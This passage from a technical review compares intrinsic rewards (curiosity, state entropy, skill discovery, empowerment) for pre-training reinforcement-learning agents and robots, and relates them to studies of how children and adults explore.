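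The researchers tested eight methods, all with the same learning algorithm. Three used curiosity rewards, and three, including DIAYN, learned skills. The other two rewarded variety in the states the agent visits. One of these, APT, uses

$$r_t\propto\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\|z_t-z_j\|$$

where $z_t$ is a description of the current state and the $z_j$ are its $K$ nearest neighbours in a sample of stored states. If the arm has often pushed the cup along the front edge of the table, another push there ends close to many stored positions and earns little. A push towards an empty back corner earns more. This pushes up the entropy of the states visited, and the agent doesn't have to predict anything.

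None of the eight methods solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40 to 70% of the reference score. The curiosity and entropy methods were competitive, while the skill methods did worse overall. When agents received joint readings, training from scratch for 100,000 steps worked about as well as most of the pre-training methods. Most methods lost 20 to 50% of their performance when agents worked from camera images.

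Results varied widely around these averages. When the four-legged robot had to walk using joint readings, an agent without pre-training scored 229. Pre-training with random network distillation raised the score to 826, but pre-training with prediction error and a learned description lowered it to 143. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed flat or fell as pre-training grew longer, which Laskin and colleagues considered perhaps the biggest drawback of these methods. The ranking of methods also depended on the length of pre-training. After only 100,000 steps, a skill method called APS had the best scores on all four of the four-legged robot's tasks from joint readings.

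### What a world model adds

Rajeswar and colleagues argued that these agents had kept the wrong things, namely policies and critics trained on the intrinsic reward, when a world model would have been more useful. The researchers therefore repeated the benchmark from images with agents based on DreamerV2, adding one improvement at a time:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No pre-training, no world model | 18% |
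| No pre-training, world model | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore (ensemble disagreement, world model) | 77% |
| The same, keeping only the useful parts at the handover | 83% |
| The same, with planning during the task | 89% |
| The same, with a different curiosity reward | 94% |

Only the last step changes the intrinsic reward, to the KL-based one that Mantiuk and colleagues later used for information gain. That change added about 5 percentage points, whereas moving from ensemble disagreement without a world model to Plan2Explore added 38. Those two agents also use different learning algorithms, so the world model may not account for the whole 38-point gain, but the choice of curiosity reward mattered much less than what the agent learned from its experience.

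Longer exploration generally helped agents that had a world model. Scores for most methods rose or held steady up to 5 million steps, with the clearest gains before 4 million. For the arm, though, random actions and skill rewards prepared the agent better than the curiosity and entropy methods did, so a sophisticated way of exploring may have no advantage over a simple one for a particular body.

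The pre-trained agent also fell well below its 94% average on some tasks. It beat the task-trained agent by 21% on the walker's flip, but reached only 82% of that agent's score at running on two legs and 71% at running on four. The researchers pointed out that the environment is almost identical before and after the switch to task goals, which makes the benchmark easier for an agent with a world model. They called for new benchmarks in which the environment changes.

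### Twenty-four rewards on one agent

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same DreamerV3 agent: nine for curiosity, four for the entropy of visited states, and eleven for what they call competency, which covers skill discovery and empowerment. They combined the rewards with three kinds of world model: DreamerV3, which reconstructs observations, and NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, which do not.

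To isolate the value of the experience collected under each reward, the researchers let each reward affect the world model only by changing what the agent did, and therefore what data the model learned from. A separate policy learned each task inside the model.

Training that policy required information about the task. During exploration, the environment also supplied the task reward, which was used to train a reward predictor but didn't affect the world model or where the agent went. "Zero-shot" here therefore means that the agent had never acted in pursuit of the task, although it did have information about it. For the robot arm, someone would have to score weeks of play for tidiness, or write a rule to score it afterwards.

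#### Before any practice on the task

The agents first explored for a million steps in each of 25 simulated control tasks, with joint readings as input. With many of the exploration rewards, they performed as well as an agent trained on the task itself. Ensemble disagreement and Never Give Up were among the best rewards. The result is impressive, but the summary score averages only the middle half of the tasks, so failing a few tasks completely would not lower it.

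Rajeswar and colleagues had found that zero-shot control was weak, though better than with no pre-training. They worked from images and relied on a planner alone, whereas Keller and colleagues trained a full policy in imagination. An agent may therefore have learned more about its environment than a short-range planner can use.

Craftax-Classic was much harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many of the entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random actions on the control tasks gave no benefit here. A plain curiosity reward did very well. It was the error in predicting the next state of the model's own memory.

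Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of the game. A walking body obeys regular physics, which a model can learn from almost any varied movement. In Craftax, the agent has to discover that it can make a table from wood and then use the table to make a pickaxe, and it can't experience later steps until it has found the earlier ones. Images alone can't explain the drop, because agents that controlled the walker from images still performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task.

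#### One agent, several tasks

Two further tests bear on whether one pre-trained agent can do a wider range of tasks. In the first, the walker explored in the environment for standing, and the researchers then trained policies for standing, walking and running in its model. They compared it with an agent that had collected its experience while learning to stand:

$$G=100\times\frac{J_{\text{intrinsic}}-J_{\text{stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}}$$

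Each $J$ is an average score on the new task. The first two are for policies trained on the explorer's experience and on the standing agent's, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is for an agent trained directly on the new task. For running, $J_{\text{task}}$ was about 553. If the policy trained on the explorer's experience scored 400 at running and the one trained on the standing agent's scored 200, the gain would be 36%.

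This comparison suits the question because both agents had the same body and surroundings but had pursued different objectives. Curiosity rewards gave the strongest transfer. When agents learned from images, curiosity and entropy rewards worked especially well with DreamerV3, while competency rewards did much worse. Standing, walking and running are closely related, so the test covers a narrow range of tasks.

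In the second, more varied test, a simulated robot arm explored a kitchen freely for a million steps, then attempted six tasks without practice. The arm trained with random network distillation succeeded with the microwave every time. No reward enabled the arm to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%.

#### After a little practice

To measure few-shot learning, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and stored experience but discarded the task policy, its critic and the reward predictor. They briefly trained replacements for these in the frozen world model. The agent then practised the task itself for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax, while the world model resumed learning.

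In Craftax, the agent pre-trained with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, so pre-training cut the task practice needed by a factor of about 6.2. This factor is approximate because the pre-trained agent always took its top-ranked action during evaluation, while the comparison curve came from a policy that still chose actions partly at random.

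The factor also excludes the 5 million steps of exploration. With them included, the pre-trained agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the agent without pre-training reached in 3.1 million. Pre-training saved 2.6 million steps of task practice, so it would have to save about as much on a second task to reduce the total number of steps. Craftax has only one task reward, so this experiment can't show whether it would.

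Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because tracking novelty on two time scales adds a kind of memory that the world model lacks. In their version, the within-episode part could compare an imagined state only with earlier states in the same 15-step imagined sequence, so any benefit from memory during imagination came from a memory no longer than that.

#### Do more elaborate rewards work better?

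The researchers also compared simple rewards with more complicated variants. The table shows how much each reward improved few-shot performance over training from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained score. Each figure is an average over nine settings: the walker from joint readings, the walker from images, and Craftax, each with the three kinds of world model.

| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate relatives | Gain |
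|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% | Prediction error with a learned description | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | MAX | 18.0% |
| | | CIG | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

MAX and CIG also estimate information gain from an ensemble, but neither improved on simple disagreement. Plain prediction error probably does well because the world model has already compressed the image, so no second learned representation is needed. The choice of environments may also have helped. None contained a television with a remote control, so the experiments barely tested the best-known weakness of prediction error, which is that it rewards agents for watching random noise.

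Proto-RL, an entropy reward that groups stored states into clusters and uses these to judge how unusual a new state is, has the largest gain in the table. Keller and colleagues still conclude that curiosity is the strongest family. They ranked all 24 rewards on six tests, then scored each family from 0 to 100 by averaging the ranks of its best four members. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. But curiosity's best four came from nine rewards, while entropy had only four in total, so every weak entropy reward lowered its family's average. Competency came last even though it had eleven rewards.

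#### When more imagination hurts

Once a world model is trained, a policy can practise in it indefinitely without taking more steps in the environment. For the image-based walker, more of this practice improved both zero-shot performance and later learning. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but made the agent worse at learning afterwards from practice in the environment itself. At 500,000 updates, zero-shot performance had stopped improving and later learning was much worse.

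Keller and colleagues think that the policy comes to rely too much on what the model already covers. Suppose the arm's model predicts blocks well but was trained on few examples of an open drawer. A policy trained to tidy for a long time in that model may settle on a routine that never uses the drawer. When the arm starts to tidy the real room, it follows this routine and collects no new data about the drawer, so the model's predictions about the drawer don't improve.

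The longest condition also differed in that its policies had trained alongside the model during exploration, not in the finished model. This difference can't account for the whole effect, because later learning had already suffered at 50,000 updates. In a game like Craftax, engineers who choose the agent with the best zero-shot score may therefore choose one that learns more slowly.

### Pre-training on empowerment

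*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* tests a different part of the proposal on its own. Its agents started each task with a policy trained to seek states of high empowerment, but no world model. Each task was to reach a certain cell in a grid.

The simplest learner was REINFORCE, which finishes an attempt and then makes the actions in it more likely in proportion to the total reward. Luck affects that total, so the updates are noisy. One variant reduces the noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual total. Actor-critic methods reduce it further with a critic's estimates. The researchers trained agents on every possible goal cell, which took 835 runs for each of these algorithms. They also tested PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, and DQN, which learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one.

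| Algorithm | What the agent receives | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Its position; one fixed goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Same | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Same | Faster learning, but a smaller gain |
| PPO | A picture of the grid; goals vary between episodes | No clear gain |
| DQN | Same as PPO | Faster learning and a better final result |

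The researchers suggest that empowerment pre-training steadies learning much as reducing noise does, so it adds less to algorithms that already do this well. The pattern among the first three algorithms fits that explanation. The PPO and DQN results are harder to interpret because those agents also had different inputs and a different arrangement of goals. The lack of a clear gain with PPO may be due as much to those differences as to the algorithm.

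A second experiment compared two ways of using empowerment. Some agents learned the mix of actions that gives the most control from wherever they are. Others learned to travel to cells where they would have more control. Both learned new goals faster than agents that started from scratch, but those that travelled did best. This is some evidence that agents benefit from seeking potential empowerment instead of only exercising the control they already have.

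Pre-training also helped less when empowerment was calculated over a horizon of only a step or so, and performance declined when the horizon was too long. The exact discount made little difference to results with discounted empowerment, so the researchers could use 0.95 throughout. REINFORCE agents pre-trained on five-step empowerment again learned faster in a version of the grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways.

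These conditions favour empowerment, because every cell served as a goal and a policy that heads for well-connected cells is a good start when the goal could be anywhere. The result might differ in a grid whose goals all lay in dead ends. The researchers also calculated empowerment from the grid's exact rules, and an agent with those rules could plan a route to any goal it was told about without practising. The experiment supports empowerment as a starting point for a policy, but it doesn't show that an agent could easily obtain that starting point in an unfamiliar environment. Estimating empowerment from recordings, as Garg and colleagues did, would address part of this problem.

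### Why empowerment looks weak in one study and strong in another

The competency rewards came last in the comparison by Keller and colleagues, who found that many of them gave no benefit in Craftax-Classic. A month earlier, SEE's agents had learned to make tools in the same game by seeking empowerment. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the game:

| | Competency rewards in Keller and colleagues | SEE |
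|---|---|---|
| Input | Images | 1,345 numbers describing the scene |
| Exploration | 5 million steps | About a billion steps |
| Control that counts | Anything in the model's memory of 8,192 numbers | 12 numbers for materials and tools |
| How far ahead empowerment looks | One step | A random later time, 20 steps on average |
| Measure of success | Score of a new policy trained on the task | Achievements unlocked while exploring |

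The amount of experience may matter most. Ji and colleagues phased out SEE's random actions over the first 100 million steps. At 5 million steps, their agent would still have been acting mostly at random, so they would have learned almost nothing about empowerment from a test of that length.

The choice of variables also gave SEE a great advantage. An agent rewarded for control over its whole memory can gain as much from turning around as from collecting wood, while one rewarded only for control over its inventory gains nothing directly from turning around. Keller and colleagues' rewards included no such hint about which variables matter, so their test is closer to the proposal's ideal of exploration without task knowledge. They suspect that images are a particular problem for competency rewards because mutual information is difficult to estimate from such rich input.

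Their four empowerment rewards were also simplified versions. One of them pays the agent

$$r_t=\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

which is high when knowing the action makes the next state much easier to predict. This measures how much the latest action affected the next state, without searching for the most control available. It also looks only one step ahead. In Craftax, a pickaxe makes no difference to the next step unless there is something to mine within reach, so such a reward gives the agent little reason to carry one. The skill rewards covered up to 15 imagined steps, but the task policies never received the skills. An agent might have learned an excellent way to gather wood and then had to learn it again from its recordings.

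Finally, 51% of a task-trained score isn't comparable with SEE's 7 to 8 achievements out of 22, because the studies measure different things. SEE's score reflects what an agent discovers without a task reward, while Keller and colleagues tested how well exploration prepares an agent for a task. Achievement counts also don't show how useful an agent's data is for training a world model, since an agent can unlock many achievements by repeating a few reliable routines and collect too little variety, or try many things clumsily and collect excellent data while unlocking few.

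C-TeC's results also depend on the set-up. In earlier tests on Craftax-Classic, it outperformed prediction error with a learned description, but in the DreamerV3 framework it gained far less than that method. This may be because its lookahead during imagination was limited to the end of a 15-step sequence.

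## Does it help when the environment itself changes?

Tests of robustness can change the layout of the environment, the objects in it, the rules they follow or the agent's own body, or disturb the agent while it works. How unfamiliar the change is also matters. If a robot arm has practised with many drawers, some opening to the left and some to the right, another drawer that opens to the left is just one more example of a familiar kind, whereas a drawer that opens only while the arm holds down a button follows a new rule. Many tests of "unseen" conditions are weaker than the word implies, because they use new examples from the range the agent trained on.

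### Varied experience can blur together

Training in many environments seems the obvious preparation for change, but it can backfire. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, studied agents that learn from recordings without rewards and can then attempt any task at once. These agents use a *forward–backward representation*. One network, $B$, describes each state with a list of numbers, and another, $F$, summarises the states that the agent will visit later if it takes a given action. When a task reward $r$ arrives, the agent calculates

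$$z=\mathbb{E}_s\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

The list $z$ describes the task, and $F^{\top}z$ predicts how much reward will follow each action, so the agent needs no further training.

Recordings interfere with each other when they come from environments that work differently. Suppose that half the drawers in the recordings open when pulled and half when pushed, and they all look the same. $F$ averages over both, so it predicts that either action opens a drawer half the time. The agent then has no reason to prefer the right action, even for a drawer in its training data. Bobrin and colleagues found this interference in a grid where doors and walls changed position between episodes.

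Their remedy is to let the agent work out which environment it is in. A transformer summarizes a short, reward-free recording of exploration in the new environment, and $F$ receives the summary as an extra input. In tests that included layouts and wind conditions missing from the training data, this achieved up to twice the return of earlier methods. The result shows that an agent needs some way to identify its surroundings as well as varied experience of them. The researchers supplied the exploratory policies that made the recordings, so the experiment does not show whether curiosity would have collected better ones.

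### ULEE: practising how to adapt

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, the independent researcher Octavio Pappalardo trains an agent to do this identification itself. The method, ULEE, produces a policy that adapts to a new task without changing its network weights. It adapts using only a memory of its recent observations, actions and rewards, which carries over from one attempt at the task to the next. Training a policy to learn in this way is called *meta-learning*.

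The policy isn't told its goal in training or in the tests. It has to try things until it gets a reward, remember what it did and repeat it faster. Training maximises the total reward over a long series of attempts, so exploring in an early attempt is worthwhile if it makes later ones succeed.

The goals come from a second policy, which acts as a rival to the main one. Each round of pre-training goes roughly as follows:

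1. The algorithm draws 2,048 environments. In each, the goal-search policy acts for two episodes of 256 steps, and every 15th state it visits becomes a candidate goal.
2. A third network predicts how difficult each candidate will be for the main policy after practice.
3. The algorithm picks one goal at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The main policy practises that goal over many episodes, and its results become training data for the difficulty predictor.
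5. The goal-search policy trains with the predicted difficulty of the states it visits as its reward, so it has to find harder goals as the main policy improves.

Difficulty here means the failure rate at the end of practice:

$$d(g)=1-\text{success rate over the last }K\text{ episodes}$$

with $K$ set to five. Suppose the arm fails its first dozen attempts to open a stiff drawer, then succeeds in four of the last five. The difficulty is 0.2. A measure based on first attempts would give 1, and the algorithm would reject the drawer as impossible. Measuring after practice lets the agent train on goals that it can reach only by adapting. Pappalardo suggests that learning progress could also be measured after practice, but has not tested this.

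### New goals, rules and maps

Pappalardo tested ULEE in the grid worlds of *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a library for meta-learning research. The agent sees a 5 by 5 area of a 13 by 13 grid divided into four or six rooms. A task might be to hold a certain object or place one object next to another. Rules can change objects, for example by turning a key into a ball when the agent picks it up. In the harder benchmarks, the agent may have to trigger such a rule before it can reach the goal. Each benchmark had a million combinations of goal, rules and objects, of which Pappalardo reserved 100,000 for testing.

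ULEE's pre-training took 5 billion steps, plus another 25% for the goal-search policy. On the reserved combinations, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as either random actions or an agent pre-trained with DIAYN. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, but in two of the three benchmarks it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

In comparisons with other curricula, an agent with random actions in place of the goal-search policy adapted a little in the first few episodes and then stagnated. Measuring difficulty after practice instead of on first attempts helped more on harder benchmarks.

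Pappalardo also trained the agents further with task rewards. On a fixed set of 2,048 test tasks, agents that started from ULEE did better throughout a billion steps of training than agents that learned from scratch, with or without a curiosity reward. On the two harder benchmarks, every agent without ULEE left at least 40% of the tasks unsolved. These comparisons don't count pre-training, which took more than six times as many steps as the task training.

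The reserved combinations are new to the agent, but they use the same kinds of goals, rules and rooms as the training set. A stronger test used 14 tasks from MiniGrid, an older collection with different layouts. The table shows average returns on some of them after 20 episodes of adaptation. A return close to 1 means quick success and 0 means failure. During pre-training, a "counts" goal requires the agent to reproduce the number of objects of each kind on the grid, while a "grid" goal requires it to reproduce the position of every object and of the agent itself.

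| Task | Random actions | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, grid | ULEE, counts | ULEE, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Use a key to reach a goal, large grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

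ULEE with counts was the only method to achieve much with locked doors. With the grid definition of a goal, the same algorithm did no better than random actions at unlocking a door. Counts probably helped because they change when the agent picks up or transforms an object, so pre-training was mostly practice at handling objects. Walking across an empty room doesn't change any counts, and on that task DIAYN with the grid definition had the highest average, although its results varied widely between runs.

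Pappalardo chose both definitions by hand and calls them task-agnostic, which is fair because neither mentions a particular task. But the choice between them determined whether the agent could open a door in a new building. As with SEE's inventory, a small piece of the designer's knowledge had a large effect on the result. A robot without ULEE's access to the full state of the grid would also sometimes misjudge whether it had succeeded, and its mistakes would affect both the goals and the difficulty estimates.

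### Curiosity and new combinations of words

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tests another kind of generalisation. Its simulated robot, which resembles a small truck with a crane, receives commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

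The robot's reward had three parts: a task reward for obeying the command, a bonus for varied movement, and a KL-based curiosity reward like the one in the experiments by Mantiuk and colleagues. A simulated tutor also named any goal the robot achieved, even by accident. The researchers compared robots without curiosity, robots curious about sight, touch and arm position, and robots that were also curious about the tutor's comments.

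After 60,000 training trials, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the experience needed, but the robots could learn to generalise without it.

The size of the vocabulary made at least as much difference as curiosity. When there were 48 possible commands instead of 180, and robots again trained on a third of them, fully curious robots succeeded with only 29% of the commands they hadn't trained on. They had trained on 16 commands rather than 60, so they saw each word in fewer combinations. At the end of standard training, curiosity added 44 percentage points to the success rate on untrained commands, and the larger vocabulary added 56.

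Generalising well can hurt performance on exceptions to a rule. In another experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of the ten robots at first obeyed the swapped commands, then got worse at them as they learned the general pattern, then improved again. Average success on these commands ended at 51%, with individual robots ranging from 5% to 90%.

Every untrained command used familiar words, objects and movements in the same arena, and the task reward was present from the start. The study supports the idea that curiosity speeds up learning from a small set of tasks, but it does not test pre-training or how a robot copes with a changed environment.

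### Robots with damaged legs, rough ground and pushes

Stefik and Price wrote in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) that developmental robotics had not yet produced systems with robust adult-level abilities, and that most projects stopped short of what a two-year-old can do. Robots have since passed some demanding tests of robustness, but mainly in walking and balancing, and with much help from their designers.

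Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*. A physical four-legged robot spent five hours learning as many different ways of moving forward as it could, practising on the predictions of a world model. The researchers then disabled single joints or whole legs. The robot tried gaits from its collection, using the result of each trial to choose the next, and in one case recovered within eight trials.

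The comparison robot learned with the same kind of world model and a reward for moving forward, but had no reason to vary its gait. The robot with many gaits did better with three of five kinds of damage, and in simulation it beat all the alternatives with five of nine. This is close to the comparison needed to test the robustness claim, because both robots learned in the same place for the same time, so a more varied environment can't explain the difference. However, each method had only two runs on the real robot, and the robot with many gaits could search for a better one after the damage, while the other had only one way to walk.

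When whole legs failed in simulation, however, a method with just eight gaits, all required to be nearly as fast as the best, did better than the larger collection. Grillotti and colleagues also warn that the results depend on which measurements define a gait. If those measurements left out the joints of the rear legs, the robot would probably learn few ways of using them and cope badly when one broke. The robot had a task reward throughout and a hand-written definition of safe postures, so the experiment supports learning varied skills alongside a task more than learning them first.

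Li, Luo and colleagues (*BFM-Zero*, 2025) came closer to the proposed order. They pre-trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a forward–backward representation, then gave it poses to reach, movements to copy or rewards to maximise, without further training. The physical robot could recover from large disturbances. When the researchers moved the policy to a different simulator, its average score on reward tasks fell by only about 7%, from 221.9 to 207.3.

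This robustness is hard to credit to the absence of a task. During pre-training, the researchers randomly varied the robot's mass, friction and joint offsets, and added disturbances and sensor noise. They also used recordings of human movement to keep the robot's behaviour natural, and penalties to protect its hardware. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to leap, climb and crawl with the help of skill discovery. The researchers then trained it further with sensor noise and randomised physics before testing it on real ground, where its crawling held up on varied terrain. Such randomisation is standard in robotics and also works with ordinary task rewards.

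There is less evidence for handling objects, which the arm would have to do. In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) introduced one novelty after another into a robot manipulation task. Their system, which combines a symbolic planner with a curiosity reward based on prediction error, adapted faster than comparable hybrid systems. Here, curiosity helped the robot explore after a change rather than prepare for changes in advance.

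In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated gripper for uncertainty about what it would feel. It learned to seek out and grasp objects without being given a task, and its recordings were good enough to train a pick-and-place policy. With four objects on the table, a gripper curious only about touch concentrated on roughly one, while a gripper also curious about what it saw divided its attention between about two. Curiosity about touch alone was slightly better preparation for the later task, which involved a single object in the same scene. The ranking might well have reversed if the task had involved an object that the touch-only gripper had ignored. Tests in an unchanged scene can therefore favour exploration that is less useful when the scene changes.

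### Is variety the real cause?

The main rival explanation is that agents become robust by training in many different situations, whoever sets the goals. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is the best example. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how AdA trained on tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it received a task reward and didn't set its own goals. Each task combined a landscape, a goal and rules, some hidden from the agent, for how objects turn into other objects. Like ULEE's policy, AdA adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

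The researchers tested AdA on 30 hand-designed tasks kept out of training. Its median score improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as the human players' median did. An agent can therefore learn to experiment, find a solution and refine it without any task-free training.

Agents trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained from a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks they did worst on. The larger of two networks benefited more. Each setting had only one training run, but these comparisons are direct evidence that variety improves adaptation. Even with varied training, AdA could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

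Neither AdA nor ULEE did well with goals chosen at random. AdA's training favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities, which worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly. Both methods use varied environments, a memory that helps the agent adapt, and practice at a suitable level of difficulty. In ULEE, the agent can also find its own goals.

Pappalardo's experiments rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that varied environments alone are enough. DIAYN did much worse than ULEE after pre-training in the same environments for about as many steps. But DIAYN's policy was not trained to adapt through memory, which could account for much of the gap. The versions of ULEE with random goal search are a better control because they had the same kind of policy and the same environments as the full method. Their weaker results show that the choice of goals matters, but they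 don't show that an agent has to choose the goals itself.

That would require a comparison with training on given tasks, and one experiment comes close. Pappalardo trained agents with task rewards on the 900,000 combinations not reserved for testing. Agents that started from ULEE did better throughout the 5 billion steps than agents that started from scratch. But by the end, the agents that started from ULEE had taken 11.25 billion steps in total, and the others had taken 5 billion. The MiniGrid test, which used new layouts, did not include an agent trained only on given tasks.

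A decisive experiment would train four agents with the same network, the same total number of steps and the same preference for goals of intermediate difficulty. The researchers would then test all four with layouts, objects and kinds of rules that none of them had met. The two explanations predict different results:

| Training | If only variety of environments matters | If self-set goals also help |
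|---|---|---|
| One environment, given tasks | Poor | Poor |
| One environment, self-set goals | Poor | Better |
| Many environments, given tasks | Good | Good |
| Many environments, self-set goals | Equally good | Best |

The given tasks should come from a different generator than the test tasks, since sharing one would favour the agents trained on the given tasks. Repeating the experiment with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 environments would show whether self-set goals can make up for a lack of variety in the environments.

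The answer matters in practice as well as in theory. According to *XLand-MiniGrid*, a single training run for AdA takes five weeks, and somebody also has to build a system that generates suitable tasks. Letting agents set their own goals could remove the need to write tasks and rewards, which would be useful even if those goals worked no better than given ones. The agents would still need varied environments. ULEE's agent invented its own goals, but its designer supplied hundreds of thousands of combinations of objects and rules. A robot arm trained at only one table can set itself any number of goals without ever encountering a drawer that opens the other way.

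## What children and adults do when they explore

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from watching children. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) imagines a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. The baby can't stand up, doesn't know what a tool is and treats chairs as obstacles. If he only tried to get closer to the sweets, he would crawl to the foot of the cupboard and reach up in vain. He does better to forget them and play. Some months later he can walk, push a chair and climb on it, which makes the problem manageable.

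The story supports the base objectives only if something like them guides children's play. Psychologists have looked for signs of this in games, in choices between toys and in where infants look.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had people play a slightly simplified version of Crafter, the game in which SEE's agents later learned to make tools. They recruited 51 children at a museum and 24 adults at a university. They analysed 26 of the children (average age 9.4), leaving out those under eight because the game was too hard for them. A short video explained the buttons, but nobody mentioned a goal and the screen showed no score. People could play for up to 20 minutes, or about 6,000 time steps.

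For comparison, the researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. One received a reward for crossing from familiar into new territory, one for the entropy of the states it visited (APT), and one for achievements and health. A fourth kind acted at random.

The researchers then calculated three quantities from each player's record. They described a state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any rise in health, food, water or energy.

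| Measure | What raises it | Relation to people's achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spreading play evenly over many states | Higher in people who achieved more |
| Information gain | Trying actions that the player has rarely tried in that state | No consistent relation |
| Empowerment | Finding that different actions have different, reliable results, in many states | Higher in people who achieved more |

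Information gain may have done badly because a player can gain information by pressing every button in front of every object, even though most buttons do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might therefore seek variety first and control later.

Some of the correlation comes from how the researchers defined the measures. A player who picks up iron for the first time unlocks an achievement and also enters a new state, which tends to raise entropy. The researchers added up empowerment over all states, so it also tends to be higher for players who have seen more of the game.

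These totals were a poor guide to what the agents were rewarded for. The agent rewarded for achievements had about as much entropy and empowerment as the one rewarded for reaching new territory, and APT, which was rewarded for entropy, ended with less of it than either. Inferring people's motives from such totals could also be misleading.

Adults did better than both intrinsically rewarded agents on every exploration score, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. But 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played *Minecraft*, which means many of them already knew that tools can be made from wood.

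### Choosing between control and variety

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked more directly what people prefer. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots, and dropping a star into one of them produced another star. The first machine always produced the same size, the second matched the size to the slot, and the third produced a random size.

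Participants first had to make things with the machines. When they needed an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct new slot on the second machine. The researchers then asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep to get more things to play with. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the paper's test statistics because the text omits them or, in one case, misprints them. The second column assumes that a person uses the three slots equally often.

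| Machine | Information from slot to size | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Size matches slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Random size | 0 bits | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

For work, both groups preferred the machine with the most empowerment. They may have chosen it because it suited the task, since anyone who has to make new things needs a machine that produces different results on demand. The question about play is closer to exploration without a task, and children showed no preference when answering it. Both groups also chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers may be noisier.

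In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried two machines themselves. On one, the slot determined the star's size while brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the one that controlled size. Children can evidently ignore random variation when they have a goal, but the study did not test whether they do so without one.

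### Following progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random. After some compulsory practice, people made 250 guesses, choosing a family before each one. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The others could play as they liked.

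The researchers modelled the appeal of a family as

$$U=w_{PC}\,PC+w_{LP}\,LP$$

where $PC$ is the number of correct answers in the last 15 guesses and $LP$ is learning progress over the same guesses. For more than 70% of people in each group, a model with both terms explained their choices better than one with either term alone. However, the average weight on learning progress was only slightly above zero, and it varied widely. Progress therefore seems to have influenced many people's choices, but some may have moved away from activities where they were improving.

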